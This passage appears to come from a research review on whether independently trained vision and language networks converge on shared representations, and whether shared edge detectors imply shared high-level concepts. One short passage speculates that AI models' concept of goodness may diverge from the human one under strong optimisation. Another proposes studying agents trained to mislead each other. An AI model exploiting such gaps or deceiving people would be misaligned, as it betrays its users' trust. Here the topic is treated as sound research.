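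It is less clear why Herbst and colleagues found so little similarity in the early language layers. Perhaps a few directions with very large variance dominate the averaged activations, as Gabriel and colleagues found in the middle layers of several transformers. Rescaling every direction to equal variance, as Shang and colleagues did, would reduce that effect, but a neighbour list computed from the original activations would still reflect it. Nobody has yet run both measures on the same grid.

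Models trained on images and text together can represent the two similarly even at the first language layer. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, studied Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They took the model's representation of a concept such as "Jupiter" at one layer and adjusted an image until its representation at that layer matched. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images showed recognisable features of the intended animal, activity or season. A vision encoder processes each image before it enters Gemma's first language layer, so this is again a match between late visual processing and early language processing. It isn't evidence that independent models converge, because Gemma learned from both kinds of data.

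### Larger collections and newer language models

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenged the Platonic hypothesis on two main grounds. The first is that 1,024 photographs are too few to test fine distinctions. If the collection contains only one sports car, its nearest neighbours may be a bus and a motorcycle in both models because nothing closer is available. With millions of photographs, the image model can find other cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

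When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the nearest one. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections. The drop persisted when they repeated the search over layers at each size up to one million, so a shift in the best layer can't explain it.

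The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. In a collection of a million photographs, that means measuring overlap among the nearest 10,000. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test measured fairly broad groupings. This qualifies Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that models share local neighbourhoods, since their neighbourhoods of ten were just as broad.

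The second challenge is to the claim that better language models are more similar to image models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia captions. For recent models, similarity levelled off even as scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning rose. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. The earlier trend partly continued when performance was measured by HellaSwag, a test of common sense that recent models have nearly mastered.

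Herbst and colleagues' results answer the second challenge. Across 21 language models, they correlated similarity to DINOv3 with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with DOCCI's more detailed ones. It was still 0.59 after another model shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length. A shortened caption might say only that a black teddy bear in a blue hat sits on a wooden floor, all of which is visible in the photograph. The correlation therefore seems to depend more on whether captions describe the picture than on how long they are. It was 0.73 for ARC, a set of science questions, but not significant for GSM8K, which tests arithmetic reasoning. Similarity to an image model therefore isn't a general measure of a language model's ability.

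The first challenge remains unanswered, because none of Herbst and colleagues' comparisons used more than 1,024 pairs. Koepke and colleagues had already tried better captions by having a model write a description of about 500 words for each of a million Wikipedia images. These descriptions raised the overlap, but it still fell as the collection grew.

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, again with long machine-written captions, to find out what the models do share. On CKA, vision–language pairs scored 83% to 92% as high as pairs of image models. They scored only 51% to 58% as high when the measure was the correlation between the rank order of all distances between images and that of the distances between captions. This rank correlation was highest, at 0.75, with three principal components of each representation, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Three is far fewer than the 100 dimensions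 in Herbst and colleagues' test, but three dimensions can separate broad groups of images without being enough to identify an image's ten nearest neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently, though one of their results fits this less well. Among images of a single ImageNet class, the rank correlation between image and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level for pairs of image models, closer than for the dataset as a whole. The models therefore seem to share some distinctions within a category when the captions describe them. Captions longer than about 100 to 250 words brought little further gain.

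### How the training objective limits agreement

Besides missing detail in the captions, another obstacle to agreement may be what the models learn to do with their inputs. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for one family of training methods, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give two related inputs, called a positive pair, similar representations while keeping the representations of all inputs spread out.

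The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, each with its own image and its own text. It also assumes that positive pairs link the same states equally often in both kinds of data, and that the training problem has only one best solution, apart from rotation. An image encoder and a text encoder trained separately to that solution then learn the same representation, up to a rotation. This follows because the training objective can be written in terms of the states alone, without pixels or words, so both encoders are solving the same problem.

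The choice of positive pairs therefore determines what the encoders share. Two captions of one photograph describe the same scene in different words, so the scene is all they have in common. Two parts of a single caption also share its author's style and choice of words. An encoder trained on such pairs may use some of its dimensions for wording, and no rotation can match those dimensions with anything in an image model. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for representations with k dimensions rescaled to equal variance, the squared error left after the best rotation is at least

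2k · (1 − ρ),

where ρ measures how much of a representation the scene explains, taking the lower value of the two encoders. With k = 32, unrelated representations would have an error of 64. For a text encoder trained on pairs of captions, ρ was 0.804, so the error had to be at least 12.6. Training on next-token prediction lowered ρ to 0.608 and raised the minimum to 25.1. The measured errors, 33.5 and 40.3, were in the expected order but well above these limits, so wording accounts for only part of the mismatch.

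Next-token prediction resembles a JEPA whose positive pairs are the beginning of a text and its continuation. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, so Balestriero and LeCun tested the prediction experimentally. On the same collection of texts, an encoder trained on different descriptions of the same image needed 21.6 million samples to reach an overlap of 0.109 with DINOv2, while next-token prediction needed 900 million to reach 0.111. A larger encoder, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia test, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 660 times as many parameters.

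These text encoders are less independent of images than an ordinary language model is, because their training relies on knowing which descriptions belong to the same image. In the large experiments, an image-captioning model also wrote two of the three descriptions. Matching descriptions by image isn't enough by itself to raise the overlap much, however. In a smaller experiment, next-token prediction on pairs of captions for the same photograph raised it only from 0.042 to 0.043.

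The theorem applies to an encoder's output, not its intermediate layers. Still, if next-token prediction forces a language model to represent wording, it makes sense that its best match with vision models comes before the layers that predict the next token.

### What captions select

Captions leave out most of the low-level detail that early vision layers represent. A caption for a beach photograph might mention a dog, a ball and the sea, but it will hardly ever give the angle of each edge or the exact shade of each patch of sand. Early layers would therefore score low against captions even if every image model represented these details identically, and independently trained image models do agree closely in their early layers. The late peak in image models shows where information about objects and scenes becomes available, but it doesn't show that models share high-level features more than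 low-level ones.

He and colleagues altered the photographs to check which parts of the content matter. Turning them grey or rotating them by 15 degrees made no notable difference to the models' similarity. Removing the background lowered it, and removing the foreground objects lowered it further. They conclude that the models share meaning rather than surface appearance. However, captions seldom depend on a slight tilt, so comparing against captions would favour features that ignore it.

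Their tests on captions suggest that much of the shared content is simpler than the meaning of a sentence. Scrambling the word order made the language model's representations much harder to predict from the photographs. But the image model's representations were no harder to predict from captions that had been scrambled or reduced to their nouns. A list of objects may therefore account for most of what captions reveal about late vision layers, even though it can't distinguish "a dog chases a man" from "a man chases a dog". Murphy and Brostow's experiment with rotated word directions also concerned named objects, and each direction had an effect only in the part of the image where they added it.

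*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that selecting images on which several image models already agreed nearly doubled those models' similarity to language models. The study does not explain what those images have in common.

A fairer comparison of depths would include captions about low-level features. Researchers could pair images of simple patterns with descriptions such as "thin stripes sloping to the left" or "a green patch beside a red one", and check whether the best-matching vision layer is then closer to the input. If it is, the depth of the best match depends on what the captions describe. If the best match is still in a late layer, that would be better evidence that language models match only the more abstract features of vision models.

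## Whether shared edge detectors are evidence for shared high-level concepts

Edge detectors are the best-known feature that separately trained networks have in common, so it is tempting to treat them as a first sign that such networks will also share concepts like "tree" or "honesty". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Independently trained image networks learn the same kinds of filters in their first layers.
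2. They do so because of structure in the world.
3. The same cause operates at higher levels of abstraction.
4. Independently trained networks will therefore share high-level concepts too.

There is good evidence that networks trained on photographs learn similar first-layer filters. Chowers and Weiss found nearly identical first-layer profiles across seeds and similar ones across architectures. Whether this suggests that the networks also share high-level concepts depends on why the filters match.

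### What the world contributes to edge detectors

The structure of the visible world is certainly part of the reason independently trained networks learn the same edge detectors. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness because most surfaces are continuous and the same light falls on large parts of a scene. Brightness changes abruptly where an object ends and something behind it comes into view. Any camera pointed at ordinary scenes will record both regularities.

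These facts are simple and local, though. The covariance of 3-by-3-pixel patches in three colours has only 378 distinct values, and these are enough to predict a first layer's profile quite well. Networks trained on celebrities' faces learn profiles very similar to those of networks trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles. The filters are therefore little help in telling which kind of picture a network was trained on.

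The training method also matters. A deep classifier works almost as well with a frozen random first layer, so Chowers and Weiss argue that another training method, such as a genetic algorithm, could reach an equally low training error without producing the usual first-layer profile. On their account, the filters match because gradient descent responds similarly to similar images.

Gradient descent can't be the only route to edge detectors, because animals have them too. *Natural Abstractions* quotes an overview by Jan Kirchner that lists neurons tuned to particular orientations in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. But Kirchner also points out that the details vary. For example, these neurons form pinwheel patterns in the visual cortex of some animals but not others.

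### Whether the same cause works in deeper layers

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proves that when a network is trained on random labels, the principal components of its first-layer weights line up with those of the data, provided that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction. This holds for any architecture, learning rate or number of labels. The proof relies on symmetry, because only the covariance of the data distinguishes one direction from another. In experiments on photographs, the weights lined up in the same way with random labels and with true ones.

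They then extended the idea to deeper layers, using no labels. They passed images through the first layer, built the second layer's filters from the principal components of its outputs, and repeated the process for the third layer. A small network that started with all three layers built this way reached 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images after 100 training steps, compared with 31% for one that started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps the figures were 56% and 53%. Starting with these layers worked as well as copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels.

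The statistics of one layer's outputs can shape the next layer without labels. In principle, this could produce object detectors. If a layer already contained detectors for wheels and windows, their activations would tend to rise together, and a principal component that added them would respond to cars. But something would first have to produce the wheel and window detectors. Principal components also capture whatever varies most, which could be the lighting or the background.

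Networks trained on true and random labels have almost the same first-layer profile, but Guth and Ménard found that they combine channels very differently. Their matching edge detectors did not mean that their deeper features were similar. This suggests that the process that produces edge detectors doesn't lead to the features that networks use to recognise objects.

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could fairly reply that it doesn't apply to a network trained on random labels, because such a network never had to learn about the world. But that means the presence of edge detectors doesn't show whether a network has learned about objects.

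Maennel and colleagues found that later layers specialise even when the labels are random. In some settings, many neurons in the later layers of VGG16 stopped responding once training switched to a new task, which left the network with less capacity to learn it. Early layers were much less affected. The contrast between general early layers and specialised later ones therefore doesn't depend on meaningful labels.

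There may be reasons to expect networks to share a concept of "tree" that don't depend on the statistics of 3-by-3 patches. Trees are separate objects, many photographs show them, and recognising one helps to predict what else is nearby. Shared edge detectors are even weaker evidence for a shared concept of "honesty", because no pattern of pixels reliably distinguishes an honest statement from a lie.

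### Whether an edge is a natural abstraction

The inference would be stronger if an edge were a natural abstraction, because edge detectors would then be an example of what the hypothesis predicts. No experiment has settled whether an edge is one, but we can reason about it from the definitions.

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant "far away". An edge on a dog's ear helps predict the next few pixels along the ear, but is little help in predicting the far corner of the photograph or what the dog will do next. Knowing that the animal is a dog helps with both. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because noise soon wipes out any effect of those movements. By this standard,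 an edge at one spot in a photograph is more like the movement of a hair than the position of the cat, because it carries little information about anything far away.

The redundancy condition leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values p₁ = s + n₁ and p₂ = s + n₂, where s is their shared brightness, with variance 9, and n₁ and n₂ are independent, with variance 1 each. Given s, the pixels are independent (mediation), and either one alone accounts for 90% of the variance in s (approximate redundancy). The shared brightness is therefore close to a natural latent, Wentworth and Lorell's term for a variable that satisfies both conditions.

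The simplest edge filter subtracts one pixel from the other:

p₂ − p₁ = n₂ − n₁.

The shared brightness cancels out, and either pixel alone accounts for only 5% of the variance in the result. The filter removes the redundant information and keeps the rest. Trained first layers do something similar when they partially whiten an image.

An abstraction discards most of the detail in an image. A first layer mainly re-encodes that detail, and later layers can still recover the brightness, so first layers don't conflict with natural abstractions.

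The example also illustrates a criticism of the theory in *Natural Abstractions*, that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each particle's position tells us which side the other is on. If we instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the redundancy disappears. Likewise, p₁ and p₂ have a correlation of 0.9, but their sum and difference are uncorrelated. Whether a photograph contains redundant information about brightness therefore depends on whether we describe it by pixels or filter outputs, and the theory has no general rule for choosing between them.

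The statistics of small patches in photographs are a better candidate for a natural latent in the first layer. If the variables are large batches of photographs, we can estimate these statistics from any batch, and once we know them, one batch gives us little more information about another. Similarly, we can measure the temperature of a gas in any part of it. The weights of a trained first layer reflect these statistics, even though its response to a single edge is not a natural latent.

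On this reading, independently trained networks learn the same natural latent in their first layers. The general properties of trees might meet the same conditions, since any large batch of trees would reveal them. That is a theoretical reason to hope that networks also share higher-level concepts, but the definitions don't guarantee that a network will learn either latent.

### The case for treating edge detectors as evidence

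Shared edge detectors remove a serious objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis but don't add much support for it. If networks hadn't agreed even on edges, few people would expect them to agree on trees. How much support the shared detectors add depends on how likely they would be under rival hypotheses. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 99% likely if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and 95% likely if networks share only simple image statistics. Finding them then multiplies its odds by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, whereas failing to find them would have divided its odds by five.

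Low-level agreement might also be a precondition for high-level agreement. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that higher-level abstractions probably depend on lower-level ones, much as a shark's shape depends on having a backbone. Sharing edge detectors would then remove one reason for two networks' higher-level features to differ. However, these edge detectors may develop in layers after the first.

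Curve detectors are somewhat better evidence than edge detectors, because they recur in several architectures and require a network to combine edges in a particular way. But the comparisons between networks rely mainly on pictures of selected neurons, and researchers notice familiar-looking features more easily than unfamiliar ones. A curve is also a local pattern, much simpler than a high-level concept such as a tree.

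The strongest reply is that researchers have directly found agreement in deeper layers. Chen and Bonner found a few shared dimensions at every depth they sampled. Training on the same labels can force networks' final layers to agree, but one of Chen and Bonner's comparisons included networks with different training objectives. *Natural Abstractions* also mentions that AlphaZero developed human chess concepts. It learned by playing against itself rather than studying human games, although people invented the rules it plays by.

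The same review also cites counterevidence. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on a task from group theory and found that the networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that copies of the language model BERT from different training runs generalised differently on new tasks.

Direct evidence of this kind doesn't depend on edge detectors. Finding the same feature for dogs in two networks trained on different data and labels would be just as informative if their first layers were completely different. Evidence from deeper layers can therefore support the claim that networks share high-level concepts without supporting the inference from shared edge detectors to shared concepts.

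Even a close match in deep layers doesn't show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state might become active whenever a dog is in view, whenever light reflects from a dog in a certain pattern, and sometimes when a horse appears in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs, the pattern of light, or "dog or badly lit horse". Two networks could share the state and score high on similarity in any of these cases.

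Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does within the network, including how later parts use it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. This is a stricter test than similarity, and work on circuits could help carry it out. They also cite Gröger and colleagues' finding that chance inflates similarity scores in larger models. That is a separate problem, because correcting for chance with better statistics would still not establish what a state represents.

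### Rival accounts of convergence

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares shared features with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but developed similar bodies because they all had to move quickly through water. Squid also hunt in water, but they have no backbone and look very different from sharks. Learners may likewise converge when they face similar pressures and diverge when some condition differs.

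According to the essay, learners should share more concepts the more they have in common. Aliens subject to the same physics as us would probably discover arithmetic and approximate objects. If they also lived at a human scale, they might have categories like containers and tools. They would likely share our concepts of apples, money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. Image networks have learned from human photographs, so they belong to this last group, and agreement between them can't show how aliens who share only our physics would think.

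Human vision and standard image classifiers both start with edge detectors, but one of the essay's examples shows that their concepts of an apple can still differ. The classifiers usually agree with people about which pictures show apples. But someone who deliberately searches for a misleading change can find barely visible noise that makes a classifier label an apple as a toaster.

According to the essay, Stanislav Fort's work made classifiers' concepts more like people's by showing the classifiers each image at several resolutions and requiring consistent answers. Making such a classifier see a cloud as a mountain required adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white areas as snow, which also makes the image look more like a mountain to people. The essay concludes that these human-like concepts depend on how the network handles scale as well as on the photographs.

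Some readers of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* questioned whether its hypothesis is a rival to the natural abstraction hypothesis. One argued that the repeated evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are two aspects of the same phenomenon. Another argued that the important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to nearly every learner. If so, the two hypotheses would often make the same predictions, differing only for concepts that depend on a narrower pressure, such as a particular training objective.

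Moral concepts may be of this kind. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* considers whether AI models such as Claude Opus 3 have learned a concept of goodness that overlaps with the human one only under present training conditions. If so, strong optimisation could exploit the places where the two concepts differ, much as the noise does with apples. One commenter otherwise sympathetic to natural abstractions doubted that "good" was one of them.

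*Abstractions are not Natural* attributes nearly all convergence to similarities between the learners. It argues that learners need similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals to converge. For instance, a learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", even if a learner with a colour camera in the same room does.

To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes two hypothetical players who see the same grid of 36 black and white squares and must each use a short program. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. The other scores points for a white rim and a black centre. According to the essay, the first player would likely develop concepts for the two halves, and the second for the rim and the centre.

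One commenter agreed that learners need similar environments but rejected the other conditions, citing infrared light, which people can't see but which became a useful concept as their abilities grew. The commenter also said that if learners with different goals failed to converge, that would be a standard way to falsify the natural abstraction hypothesis, provided the goals required general-purpose abilities. The grid game requires very few. Another commenter pointed out that if both players shared one grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

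Networks learn edge detectors whether they are trained to recognise objects or to memorise random labels, which is evidence against the idea that every shared feature requires similar goals. But all these networks received similar photographs and learned by gradient descent, so this is weak evidence about learners with different sensors or training methods.

*Abstractions are not Natural* includes a compromise from Alex Altair, who suggested measuring how quickly a learner's concepts change as its goal changes. If only an extremely different goal changed them substantially, the concepts could count as natural even though some strange learner would always lack them.

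Agreement might also rise and fall as features become more abstract. One conjecture in online discussions of the hypothesis is that learners agree closely on basic percepts such as edges, less closely on how these combine, and closely again on everyday objects such as cats and trees. The reasoning is that the world produces separate objects, whereas there may be many good ways to combine curves into parts. Agreement would fall again for more specialised knowledge, such as the details of cat behaviour or fluid dynamics. At the most abstract level, learners would largely share logic and mathematics but differ in philosophical outlook, as people with similar experiences do.

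If this is right, networks will agree on "tree", but their shared edge detectors give no reason to expect it, because agreement on objects has a separate cause. Evidence from image networks can't yet confirm that cause. Mehrer and colleagues found that similarity between copies of AlexNet was lowest after the convolutional layers and rose before the output, but the rise could be explained by the networks being trained on the same labels.

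In physics, a description that works at one scale doesn't always supply the right concepts for another. Treating light as rays works well for most lenses, but it fails at the bright curves that form where rays crowd together, such as the curve of light inside a cup. Explaining these curves properly requires ideas about waves. The parallel is loose because the levels of abstraction in an image network aren't physical scales, so it is a reason for caution about inferring shared high-level concepts from shared edge detectors rather than evidence about networks.

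The mathematical theory of natural abstractions doesn't yet show that networks with the same edge detectors will also share high-level concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) noted that no theorem showed that many kinds of learner would acquire similar concepts, or that natural abstractions formed a discrete set. Many of the results also concerned what remains predictable at infinite distance, where even the speed of a gear is lost in noise. The later theorem by Wentworth and Lorell doesn't show that training will produce such concepts either.

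The theory describes information, but the similarity of two layers also depends on how the networks encode it. Encryption can scramble a message without losing any information, while making it practically impossible to read. Similarly, two networks could contain equivalent information about trees without having any feature that researchers would recognise as shared.

### What a discriminating test would vary

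A test of these accounts would change the learners' circumstances one at a time and then all together. The table shows what each side of the debate over *Abstractions are not Natural* would expect for everyday objects, assuming the learners are highly capable and have general-purpose goals.

| What differs between learners | Natural abstraction hypothesis | *Abstractions are not Natural* |
|---|---|---|
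| Environment | Concepts may differ | Concepts may differ |
| Sensors | Mostly the same concepts | Different concepts |
| Architecture and computing limits | Mostly the same concepts | Different concepts |
| Training objective | Mostly the same concepts | Different concepts |

Researchers could simulate a world of solid objects and let some networks observe it through a colour camera, others through a laser scanner that measures distance, and others through sonar. Some would learn to predict the next moment, some to fill in missing observations, and some to move objects to a target. The architectures should differ too, and an evolutionary search could train a few small networks in place of gradient descent. A second simulated world, made of swirling fluids with no lasting objects, would show whether networks form object concepts anyway.

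Researchers should score similarity separately for each level of concept. They could use pairs of scenes that differ in only one respect. In one pair a stripe on a box might tilt the other way, in another the box might become a ball, and in a third a container might gain a hole so that it no longer holds water. They would measure how each pair changes one network's representation and check whether it produces a similar change in another network. They would need to search for the best-matching layers, since a sonar network might identify a ball in an earlier or later layer than a camera network does. Shuffled pairs and untrained networks would provide baselines.

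The same experiment could test whether shared edge detectors are evidence for shared concepts. If they are, then among pairs of networks whose data and objectives are equally similar, the pairs with more similar edge detectors should also have more similar object concepts. Freezing the first layer of some networks at its random initial weights would test this more directly. If the object concepts in those networks still matched the ones in ordinary networks, the match couldn't depend on first-layer edge detectors.

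Another experiment could test whether natural abstractions form a discrete set. Researchers could train many networks on simulated gears, training each to predict several different mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature. Each network would need to represent at least two numbers, but any two independent mixtures would be enough. It would support the hypothesis if most networks still developed separate features for speed and temperature, and count against it if each learned its own pair of mixtures. Researchers would need a similarity measure that is sensitive to rotations, which rules out measures such as CKA and Procrustes similarity.

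Testing for a shared concept of honesty would require an environment with agents that communicate, as well as objects. Without using any human text, researchers could train agents that send each other signals and sometimes gain by misleading one another. They could then check whether agents with different goals develop a similar feature for whether a signal matches the information its sender has. That feature would be much simpler than the human concept of honesty, but the agents couldn't have copied it from people.
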